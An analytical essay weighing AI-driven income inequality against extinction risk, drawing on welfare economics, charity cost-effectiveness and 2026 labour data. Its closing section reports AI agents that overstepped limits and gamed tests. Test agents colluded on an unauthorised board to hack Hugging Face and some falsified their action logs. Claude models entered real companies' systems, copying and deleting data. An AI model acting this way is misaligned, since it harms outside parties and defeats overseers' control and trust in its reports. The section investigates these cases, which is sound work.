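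The conclusion depends on the totalist view of future people and on the discount rate. Leigh objects to applying ordinary discount rates to lives. He points out that at 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today.

Shulman and Thornley want more spending on extinction risk, but they object on political grounds to justifying it by the loss of future generations. If that loss would be overwhelming, a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice today. A government might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would not accept this. They add that going beyond ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce risk only slightly further, because ordinary analysis already justifies funding the most effective measures, and each new measure leaves less risk for the next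 one to remove. In their example, safer laboratories and better monitoring would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. The first measure would remove 0.5 percentage points, and the second only 0.25.

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully. He challenges the mathematics in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

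*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If *r* is 20%, close to Ord's estimate for all existential risks in the next hundred years, the future is worth only as much as four centuries, because humanity will probably not last long. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v*, whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth prevents more danger, but the future it protects is worth less, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

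Thorstad then tries assumptions more favourable to spending on existential risk. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Assumption | Value of the cut |
|---|---|
| Every century has the same value and risk | 0.1 |
| The same cut applies to every future century | 0.6 |
| Value grows in proportion to the number of centuries | 0.5 |
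| Value grows with the square of the number of centuries | 4.5 |
| Risk falls to 0.1% per century after 2 centuries | 16 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% per century after 2 centuries | 160 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% per century after 10 centuries | 27 |
| Risk falls to 0.01% per century after 50 centuries | 0.1 |

Reducing extinction risk has very large value only if the period of danger is short and lasting safety follows. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. That person should do almost anything to survive the weekend. Someone who faced the same daily risk for a year would almost certainly die, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

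People who believe in such a "time of perils" have argued that humanity will become wiser, spend more on safety as it gets richer, or spread to other planets. Thorstad finds none of these arguments convincing. Settling Mars would protect people from an asteroid, but perhaps not from a hostile superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth.

His analysis leaves out AI's potential to end the danger, which he mentions only in a footnote. This is a serious gap for a comparison between AI takeover and inequality. Commenters on the forum post *Summary* argued that well-aligned AI is the main reason many people expect lasting safety, because it could detect and stop later threats. Another commenter replied that AI would have to reduce the risk to almost nothing for the gain to be astronomical. Permanently halving a 20% risk would be a large gain, but it would extend the expected future only from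 four centuries to nine.

Thorstad also gives too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right, as a commenter argues in the discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the constant-risk model is correct and a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries. The average value of the cut is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160, or about 16 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the model this person thinks is probably wrong. To avoid this result, one must either be very confident that lasting safety is impossible or refuse to let unlikely but enormous gains dominate a decision.

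Existential risk is still important under the constant-risk model, since a tenth of the value of a century of human life is a great deal. Thorstad accepts that some safety measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. He argues against the claim that these measures outweigh everything else.

Counting future generations can also make inequality more important, if it becomes permanent. In the constant-risk model with a 20% risk, suppose that a permanent oligarchy would destroy a quarter of the value of every century. Lowering its probability by ten percentage points would be worth 0.1 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.1 centuries, the same as cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%. A long future therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction over preventing ordinary inequality, but does so much less when the inequality would be permanent.

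### What the same money could do for the poor

A measure can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money if something else would save more lives. Much of the best evidence on cheap ways to save lives comes from GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. GiveWell (2021, figures updated November 2025) estimates that its top charities save a life for between $3,500 and $5,500. These charities provide malaria nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A supplements and incentives for vaccination. The overall figure in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) is similar. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities and expects the programmes to save about 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life.

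The world has about 8.2 billion people, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million expected lives. If global health charities can save a life for $5,000, they would need $410 billion to save as many. Counting only people alive today, AI safety spending is at least as cost-effective as global health if it costs at most about $410 billion to cut the risk by one percentage point.

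Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, well below what US agencies are willing to pay. If lives elsewhere count too, the cost falls to about $80,000, or $16,000 with their more optimistic estimate of the effect. Charities can save a life for less than either amount. A US government that considers only its own citizens could reasonably fund the package, but a donor who values everyone equally would need another reason to prefer it to those charities. That reason could be concern for future generations, or the belief that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. The AI part of the package might also be far more effective than the package's average.

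Only a limited number of lives can be saved for $5,000 each. A little over four million young children die each year in poorer countries, so 82 million lives equals about 19 years of those deaths. The cost also rises as charities move beyond the places with the most disease. In one of GiveWell's examples, the first $1 million of malaria nets goes to the worst-affected areas and saves lives for $5,000 each, but the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves lives for $8,000 each.

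This may already be happening on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell in July 2026. According to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), in 2026 GiveWell lowered the minimum value it requires of a grant from eight times its benchmark to six, so the weakest grant it accepts now does a quarter less good per dollar. Spending $410 billion, nearly a thousand times what GiveWell directed in 2025, would raise the cost of saving a life much further and so save fewer than 82 million lives. An AI programme could therefore cost more than $410 billion and still compare well, if it removed a full percentage point of risk.

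Shulman and Thornley's estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on AI safety is now badly out of date. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The amounts listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a forum digest of philanthropic funders, add up to roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026, though the digest counts some money twice. These totals leave out spending by AI companies and governments.

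Even $1.8 billion is only about a twentieth of the $33 billion a year that the corrected version of Jones's simple formula suggests. To save as many living people as GiveWell's charities could with the same money, the $1.8 billion would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.0044 percentage points, or one in 23,000. That may be easy to believe for someone who expects AI safety research to make any real difference, but may not be for someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely or that the research mostly helps companies build more capable systems.

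More money will not reduce the risk in proportion, because somebody has to find good projects and people to run them. Coefficient Giving's staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they closed an open call for proposals because they had too few people to run it and recruit founders for new organisations at the same time. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, explores a scenario in which funding jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028 but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. Funders already expect to give more than $0.92 billion this year, so his limit may be too low, or they may be spending some of the money badly.

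Much of any further increase in spending would come from the AI boom. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of donations depends on AI companies listing their shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, a tiny fraction of its holdings. So the fortunes that widen the gap between rich and poor may also fund much of the work on extinction risk, and their owners will decide how much of that work gets done.

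The comparison with malaria nets is useful to a donor, but it does not weigh extinction against inequality. If a net saves a child in a poor Nigerian village, the gap in survival between rich and poor narrows, but the child's family has no more income and the rich have no less. Measured income inequality may even rise slightly, because one more person lives on very little. GiveWell spent only 3% of its 2025 funds on programmes meant to raise the incomes of the very poor. A tax on the owners of AI that paid everyone an allowance would narrow the income gap whether or not it saved lives. A price per life saved is not enough to judge what such a tax is worth, because it leaves out the value of sharing the same income more equally.

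## Measuring inequality and extinction risk on one scale

Economists measure the harm of inequality as the share of its total consumption a society would give up to have the rest divided equally. With an estimate of the value of life, they can convert that share into an equivalent risk of extinction. Few studies of AI make this conversion, although the tools for it are standard.

### The equally distributed equivalent

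The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the usual method in 1970. Suppose that one person consumes $80,000 a year and another $20,000. Their average is $50,000, but an extra dollar does more good for the poorer person, so the two would have the same total welfare if each consumed somewhat less than $50,000. Atkinson called this lower amount the equally distributed equivalent:

*E* = (average of *c*<sup>1−γ</sup>)<sup>1/(1−γ)</sup>

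If utility curvature (γ) is 2, *E* is $32,000, and inequality wastes 36% of what the two people consume. If γ is 1, the formula becomes a geometric mean, so *E* is $40,000 and the waste is 20%. If γ is 0, inequality wastes nothing. As γ rises without limit, *E* falls toward the poorer person's $20,000.

People can mean two things by a high γ. One is a factual claim that extra consumption quickly loses its value as a person gets richer. The other is a moral view that society should favour the poor more than that claim alone would justify.

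### Weights in official guidance

Governments mostly use distributional weights, which apply the same idea to one policy at a time. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for judging public spending, gives each income group this weight:

(national median income ÷ the group's median income)<sup>1.3</sup>

The exponent is an estimate of γ from a review of international evidence. A pound counts as £2.46 if it goes to a household on half the median income, and as £0.41 if it goes to one on twice the median. A £1,000 tax on the richer household would therefore break even if only £165 reached the poorer one. Officials must show the unweighted result beside the weighted one, so a minister can see how much the case for a policy depends on the weights.

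US agencies had a similar option for about a year. The November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on judging regulations, allowed weights based on the marginal utility of income (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The budget office rescinded it that same month (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

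The UK method also allows for catastrophe, but does so in the discount rate. The 3.5% rate consists of 0.5% for impatience, 2% for rising incomes and 1% for catastrophic risk, according to *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*. A higher allowance for catastrophe makes future benefits count for less, which favours consuming more now, but it puts no value on preventing the catastrophe. The 2% for rising incomes also assumes a γ of 1, although the weights assume 1.3. For *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, published in June 2026, the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom whether the 1% allowance still accounts correctly for catastrophic risk.

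British officials discount effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, a lower rate than they use for income, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. A death prevented in 50 years therefore keeps nearly half of its value, while an income gain at that date keeps about a fifth. This favours spending on extinction risk over spending on inequality, which is reasonable if everyone will be richer in 50 years. But if AI raises average income without raising the incomes of the poor, an extra pound will do them as much good then as now, and the case for discounting it at the higher rate disappears.

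Weights are also inaccurate for large changes. If γ is 2 and a worker's consumption falls from 1 to 0.5, a weight fixed at the starting level gives a welfare loss of 0.5. The true loss is 1, because each dollar lost matters more than the one before. AI could change incomes by at least that much, so a comparison should use the whole utility function.

### A worked comparison

Jones's function is convenient for this purpose because it already includes the value of being alive. With γ = 2 it is

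*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*

where 1 is average US consumption today, about $40,000 a year, and death counts as 0.

Suppose AI doubles average consumption from 1 to 2. The table splits the population into two halves and compares three ways of dividing consumption between them. The distributions are invented to illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

| | Consumption of the richer half | Consumption of the poorer half | Average welfare | Equally distributed equivalent | One-time extinction risk that would cost as much |
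|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 | none |
| Moderate gap | 3.2 | 0.8 | 6.22 | 1.28 | 4.3% |
| Extreme gap | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4.37 | 0.38 | 33% |

With the moderate gap, the richer half has a welfare of 6.69 and the poorer half 5.75. The average is 6.22, which is 4.3% below the 6.5 that equal shares would give. A society with equal shares and a 4.3% chance of immediate extinction would have the same expected welfare, so on this scale the moderate gap is as bad as that extinction risk.

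The moderate gap wastes 36% of consumption but only 4.3% of welfare. The welfare loss is smaller because, in Jones's function, most of a comfortable person's welfare comes from being alive, and of the two harms only extinction takes that away.

These figures assume that the gap lasts forever. If it closed after 50 years, leaving everyone with 2, the moderate gap would be as bad as a 2.7% chance of extinction at a discount rate of 2%. At a discount rate of 0.5%, the figure would be about 1%, because those 50 years would make up a smaller share of the future that extinction would destroy. The figure also falls if the gap is less likely. A 50% chance of a permanent moderate gap is as bad as a 2.2% chance of extinction.

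Inequality also changes how much extinction risk is worth taking. Without AI, everyone in the example would have a welfare of 6. A society that expected equal shares should accept AI if the risk of extinction were below 7.7%. If it expected the moderate gap, the limit would be 3.5%. If it expected the extreme gap, it should refuse AI even with no risk of extinction.

### Where the function breaks down

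Jones fitted his function to the average American and did not design it for people with much lower incomes, where it gives absurd results. It gives no positive value to a life lived on less than one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Average income in Sub-Saharan Africa is well below that, at about €10 a day. Taken literally, the function implies that the average person there would be better off dead and that a charity does harm by giving out malaria nets.

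The function goes wrong even before that point. Jones cites an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that a year of life can never be worth less than a year's consumption, since people would give up at least that much to get the consumption the year brings. With γ = 2, the function breaks this rule when consumption is below about $11,400 a year. In the extreme gap, the poorer half consumes $8,000 a year, and the function values a year of their lives at less than five months of that consumption. The 33% figure therefore deserves little trust.

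The next table repeats the calculation for other values of γ. In each row a year of life is still worth 6 years of consumption to the average American.

| γ | Moderate gap equals an extinction risk of | Extreme gap equals an extinction risk of | Yearly consumption at which life has no value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 12% | $100 |
| 1.3 (the UK weights) | 3.8% | 17% | $1,300 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 33% | $5,700 |
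| 3 | 4.5% | 96% | $11,100 |

The choice of γ barely affects the result for the moderate gap but almost entirely determines the result for the extreme gap. This is because the extreme result depends on how bad life is at $8,000 a year, which we can't determine from the evidence from average Americans.

A γ of 1 gives the most believable results for poor people. But it also implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a higher γ. A single value of γ may not describe both the very poor and the very rich.

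Another remedy is to keep γ at 2 and lower the consumption level at which life has no value. If that level were $500 a year, the moderate gap would be as bad as a 0.35% risk of extinction. But the average American would then value a year of life at 79 years of consumption, or more than $3 million, which is 13 times what Jones's evidence suggests. Growiec and Prettner use a scale that puts today's consumption at about 47,000 times bare subsistence, and on that scale the moderate gap is as bad as a 0.0006% risk of extinction.

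So two economists who agree on γ, the distribution of income and how long it lasts could still disagree by a factor of several thousand about how inequality compares with extinction. They would only need to disagree about how poor a person must be before life stops being worth living. Surveys of very poor people, unlike more work on growth rates, could narrow this disagreement.

The function also counts only what people consume. For inequality, it leaves out the political power that money buys and the resentment that a wide gap may cause even among people who are not poor. For extinction, it leaves out any value in the survival of humanity or its culture beyond the value of individual lives.

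### Inequality aversion as a separate choice

Atkinson's formula uses a single number for how quickly people tire of extra consumption and how strongly society should favour the poor. Growiec and Prettner's general welfare function has a separate parameter for each. The planner first combines everyone's consumption into one figure,

(*c*₁<sup>μ</sup> + *c*₂<sup>μ</sup> + … + *c*<sub>N</sub><sup>μ</sup>)<sup>1/μ</sup>

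and then applies the utility function to it. The parameter μ measures inequality aversion, and a lower μ means more of it. At μ = 1 the planner simply adds up consumption. As μ falls without limit, the planner looks only at the poorest person, a position that economists name after the philosopher John Rawls. In a population of fixed size, averaging inside the brackets instead of adding gives Atkinson's equivalent, with μ in place of 1 − γ.

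Here is the result if the planner averages in this way and then uses Jones's function with γ = 2:

| Inequality aversion | Moderate gap equals an extinction risk of | Extreme gap equals an extinction risk of |
|---|---|---|
| None (μ = 1) | 0% | 0% |
| μ = −1 | 4.3% | 33% |
| Rawlsian (only the poorest half counts) | 11.5% | 69% |

Growiec and Prettner call the μ = 1 planner "Benthamite", after the founder of utilitarianism, if it also values a larger population. The name is misleading here. A utilitarian who adds up each person's welfare cares how consumption is shared, because an extra dollar adds more to a poorer person's welfare than to a richer person's. With γ = 2, adding up welfare gives the results in the middle row. The planner in the top row would be indifferent to half the population starving if the other half consumed enough to make up for it.

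Growiec and Prettner warn that even an AI that sincerely aimed at human welfare would need some value of μ, and many people would disagree with its choice. An AI with strong inequality aversion would redistribute until everyone consumed the same amount, while one with none would ignore distribution. Either outcome could be bad for many people, even though the AI would be aligned in principle.

*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a forum guide for researchers, treats the discount rate and inequality aversion as value choices that should guide which AI risk an economist works on. People who give future welfare full weight should probably work on existential risk, while Rawlsians should focus on harm to the worst-off. The second recommendation does not always follow, because extinction kills the worst-off too. The Rawlsian planner in the table considers a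 permanent moderate gap as bad as an 11.5% risk of extinction, so a 20% risk would worry such a planner more than the gap.

### Values of life that depend on income

Jones's function shows how much more spending a cost-benefit test would justify to protect the rich than the poor if it used each person's own willingness to pay. The last column of the table multiplies each dollar value by a distributional weight, which is 4 for the poorest person and 0.25 for the richest.

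| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | In dollars | In dollars, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $40,000 | 6 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| $80,000 | 13 | $1,040,000 | $260,000 |

The richest person would pay 21 times as much as the poorest for a year of life, mostly because a dollar matters less to the richer person. Weighting dollars to correct for this reduces the ratio to 1.3. The remaining difference comes from the function's assumption that a richer life contains more welfare, and someone who thinks all lives count equally would remove it too.

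A fair comparison has to use the same weights for both harms. Suppose an analyst multiplies a poor worker's lost wages by four because she is poor, but values each year of her life at the unweighted $50,000 she would pay for it. Her death then counts for a quarter of what it should relative to her wages, and inequality looks too important beside extinction. An analyst who values every life at the US average but leaves wages unweighted makes the opposite mistake, and extinction looks too important wherever people are poorer than the US average.

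### Who should accept the gamble

Under Jones's rule for when to stop using AI, rich and poor people should make different choices. With growth of 10% a year and an annual extinction risk of 2%, people should accept the risk if a year of life is worth at most 5 years of their consumption. For the average American it is worth 6 years, so he should refuse. For someone with half his consumption it is worth 2.5 years, so she should accept. She should want to keep using AI for more than five years, until she consumes 86% of today's average, by which time the total chance of extinction would be about 10%. Because they would share the risk, one of them will have to accept the other's choice.

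The poorer person should refuse too if her own consumption grows by less than 5% a year while the average grows by 10%. The result also depends on γ. At γ = 1, a year of her life is worth 5.3 years of her consumption, so she should refuse even if she gets her full share of the growth.

The same is true of whole societies. Suppose half the population consumes 1.6, the other half consumes 0.4, and γ is 2. If AI doubled everyone's consumption, this society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 12.6%, because its poorer half has so much to gain. The limit for a society that starts out equal would be 7.7%. If the richer half of the unequal society took all the growth and rose from 1.6 to 3.6, that society's limit would be 3.1%.

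Growiec and Prettner say that omitting μ makes their estimates of the harm from misaligned AI conservative. The example supports this claim if the gains from AI go mainly to the rich. But if poor people receive a full share, concern about inequality can be a reason to take a larger risk with AI.

Rich people will probably decide whether to accept a risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth. By Jones's rule with γ = 2, someone who consumes 100 times the average should refuse 10% growth if the annual extinction rate is above 0.014%. Yet Growiec and Prettner observe that the political leaders and chief executives likely to make this choice seem unusually willing to run existential risks. These leaders may think the danger is tiny, or they may value something the model omits, such as power or a much longer life. A γ of 1 would explain part of their willingness, because it raises the threshold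 to about 0.9%.

### Priority to the worst-off

Prioritarians hold that the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the example of a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi. A hundred dollars might help this person as much as a poor one, but a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person.

This view may make inequality look either worse or less bad compared with extinction, because extinction leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose a prioritarian counts the square root of each person's welfare in Jones's function. If she applies the square root to what each person can expect before anyone knows whether humanity will survive, the moderate gap is as bad as a 4.5% risk of extinction, slightly more than the 4.3% without priority for the worst-off. If she applies it to how people actually end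 up, the figure falls to 2.3%, because dead people are then the worst-off and giving them priority adds more weight to extinction than to the gap.

Bostrom applies prioritarianism to a different question, when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only people already alive. In his simplest model they have an average of 40 years left, and a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. Launching at once raises their life expectancy if the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When he assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time, the best policy is often to wait between a few months and several years.

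Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier AI launch, because they have less to lose and many of them will die during a delay. Giving priority to the worst-off therefore shortens the optimal delay. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is lower.

Bostrom considers one prioritarian view that supports the opposite conclusion. This view, which he calls the "full cup" view, holds that it is bad to die before about 70, but that living far beyond that adds little. On this view, young people are the worst-off because they have not yet had their 70 years, and a dangerous AI launch could take those years from them. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks people find extra years in old age unappealing mainly when they expect illness and loneliness, which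 AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom cautions, however, that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he excludes future generations, whose interests would favour a longer delay.

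Bostrom sets aside the question of who would gain most from AI, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with inequality. His claim that the poor should prefer an early launch assumes that they would receive the treatments. If a person with 40 years left has only a 10% chance of getting them and otherwise lives as long as before, the highest extinction risk worth taking falls from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance it falls to 25%, and with no chance, any risk of extinction is too high.

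## Observed harm to workers and observed misbehaviour by AI agents

The worked comparisons of inequality and extinction used invented income gaps, but economists can now track real jobs and pay since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The closest thing to field data on the danger from AI itself comes from 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of real companies and investigators studied what the agents had done. Neither the economic data nor the investigations cover transformative AI.

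### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed labour-market evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for over 26 million workers at US firms. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could take over their tasks.

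They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment was therefore 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

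Youth employment at these firms fell by only 1.9%, not by 19%. The 19% shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing them. Young workers in exposed jobs left or lost those jobs less often than before. Workers of this age made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the shortfall amounts to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample.

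Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it did comes from Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce that difference.

Other explanations still matter a good deal. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after adjusting for other differences between those occupations.

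| Adjustment | Gap between the most and least exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8, which could be due to chance |

Iscenko and Millet (2026), who call the diagnosis "flawed", are among those who suggested rising interest rates as an alternative cause. Rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But adjusting for them barely changes the gap, which kept widening after rates had started to fall. Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the estimate adjusted for education, 9 points, is better. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, that adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is closer to the truth.

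The effect also looks smaller nationally than in the payroll data. ADP's clients include few very small firms, and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points at these firms but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey result is also compatible with no gap. AI has probably made it harder for young Americans to enter some occupations, but the national effect may be well below 19%.

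### The same pattern abroad, with exceptions

French employers seem to have reacted similarly. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Fewer permanent contracts are ending too, as people who already have jobs keep them, so total employment can hold steady while newcomers find it harder to get hired.

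In 2025, 35% of Norway's workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15%. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there used three different methods to compare young workers in more and less exposed occupations, and found no evidence that AI had made the young particularly vulnerable. If widespread use of chatbots were enough to keep young people from finding work, Norway should have been among the first places where this happened.

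In Sweden, young people are faring worse in fields exposed to AI while employment of older workers rises. However, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) still considers the net effect on employment uncertain, because AI can replace workers but also raise productivity enough to increase demand for them.

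Call centres matter for inequality between countries because they have given many people in poorer countries a first office job. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. The timing fits the spread of chatbots but does not rule out other causes.

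The Philippines has so far escaped the worst of the harm to workers, though it might have been expected to suffer first. The economist J.C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. The industry also covers information technology and other business services, so it can grow while call centres elsewhere shrink. Even there, creating enough entry-level jobs is difficult.

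### From jobs to inequality

These studies count jobs and hires, which are a poor guide to inequality. Suppose a firm pays ten people $50,000 each and its owner makes $100,000. If AI lets the owner leave one post empty and keep the salary, employment falls by 10% and labour's share of the firm's income drops from 83% to 75%. If AI instead brings the owner another $100,000 in profit while all ten workers stay on the same pay, employment stays the same but labour's share drops to 71%.

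Occupations exposed to AI pay more than average, so fewer graduates entering them could narrow the income gap between office and manual workers while widening the gap between young and old.

Wage gaps have so far changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that trends in base pay differed little by age or exposure to AI. A European Central Bank study of the United States found that employment grew about 15 percentage points less between 2019 and 2025 in jobs at high risk of replacement by AI than in jobs at low risk, according to Invezz's *ECB study flags limited impact of AI boom on US jobs* (2026). The study found no matching gap in wages, according to the summary in thenote.app's *AI and the US labour market*. Wages may be slow to adjust. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and company shares, which make up more of earnings in highly paid, exposed jobs, so a gap could open among high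 earners without appearing in the payroll data.

The division of income between workers and owners matters more for the forecasts of extreme inequality. If labour's share of US national income fell by one percentage point from its long-standing level of about 60%, roughly $280 billion a year would move from workers to owners. The share moves with the business cycle, so economists would need several years of data to tell a lasting fall from a cyclical one.

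Wealth from AI is easier to see but harder to interpret. The OpenAI Foundation alone holds OpenAI equity and share rights worth about $167 billion, and founders, employees and investors also own large stakes in AI companies. These values reflect the profits investors expect from AI. If those profits never arrive, much of the wealth will disappear without AI having taken anything from workers. A foundation's holdings also differ from a family fortune because the foundation can spend them on other people. The World Inequality Lab's longer record can't isolate AI's contribution either, because the very rich were pulling ahead long before ChatGPT.

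Jones's utility function gives a rough estimate of the measured harm. Suppose AI caused the whole American hiring gap, that the gap is 1.2% of all jobs, and that each missing job halves one person's consumption for ten years. If γ is 2, each of these people loses a sixth of her welfare during those years. At a discount rate of 2%, their combined loss is as bad for society as a one-time extinction risk of about 0.04%. These assumptions are pessimistic, because many of these people will have found other work, but the result is still only about a hundredth of the 4.3% risk equivalent to a permanent moderate gap. The economic case for treating inequality as comparable to extinction therefore depends mainly on what AI may do later.

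### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, but it intended the agents to work separately and without direct access to the internet. Instead, hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

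OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the episode on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that were already active on the board.

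The test's designers had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents worked out the hidden data another way, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

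In its first account, OpenAI (2026) gave a slightly different motive, saying the models were trying to get the test solutions themselves. In both versions they were trying to pass a test. But METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

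At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% did so, apparently only in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people, but the altered record would also have misled a person reading it.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's later checks found no bulk extraction of data, but Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that such findings cover only the machines and logs the company examined.

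METR did not assess the extent of the damage, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question matters most for existential risk. The counts are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

### Four break-ins by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

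| Model | What it did | How it treated the signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
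| An internal research model | Entered the accounts of unrelated third parties | Concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
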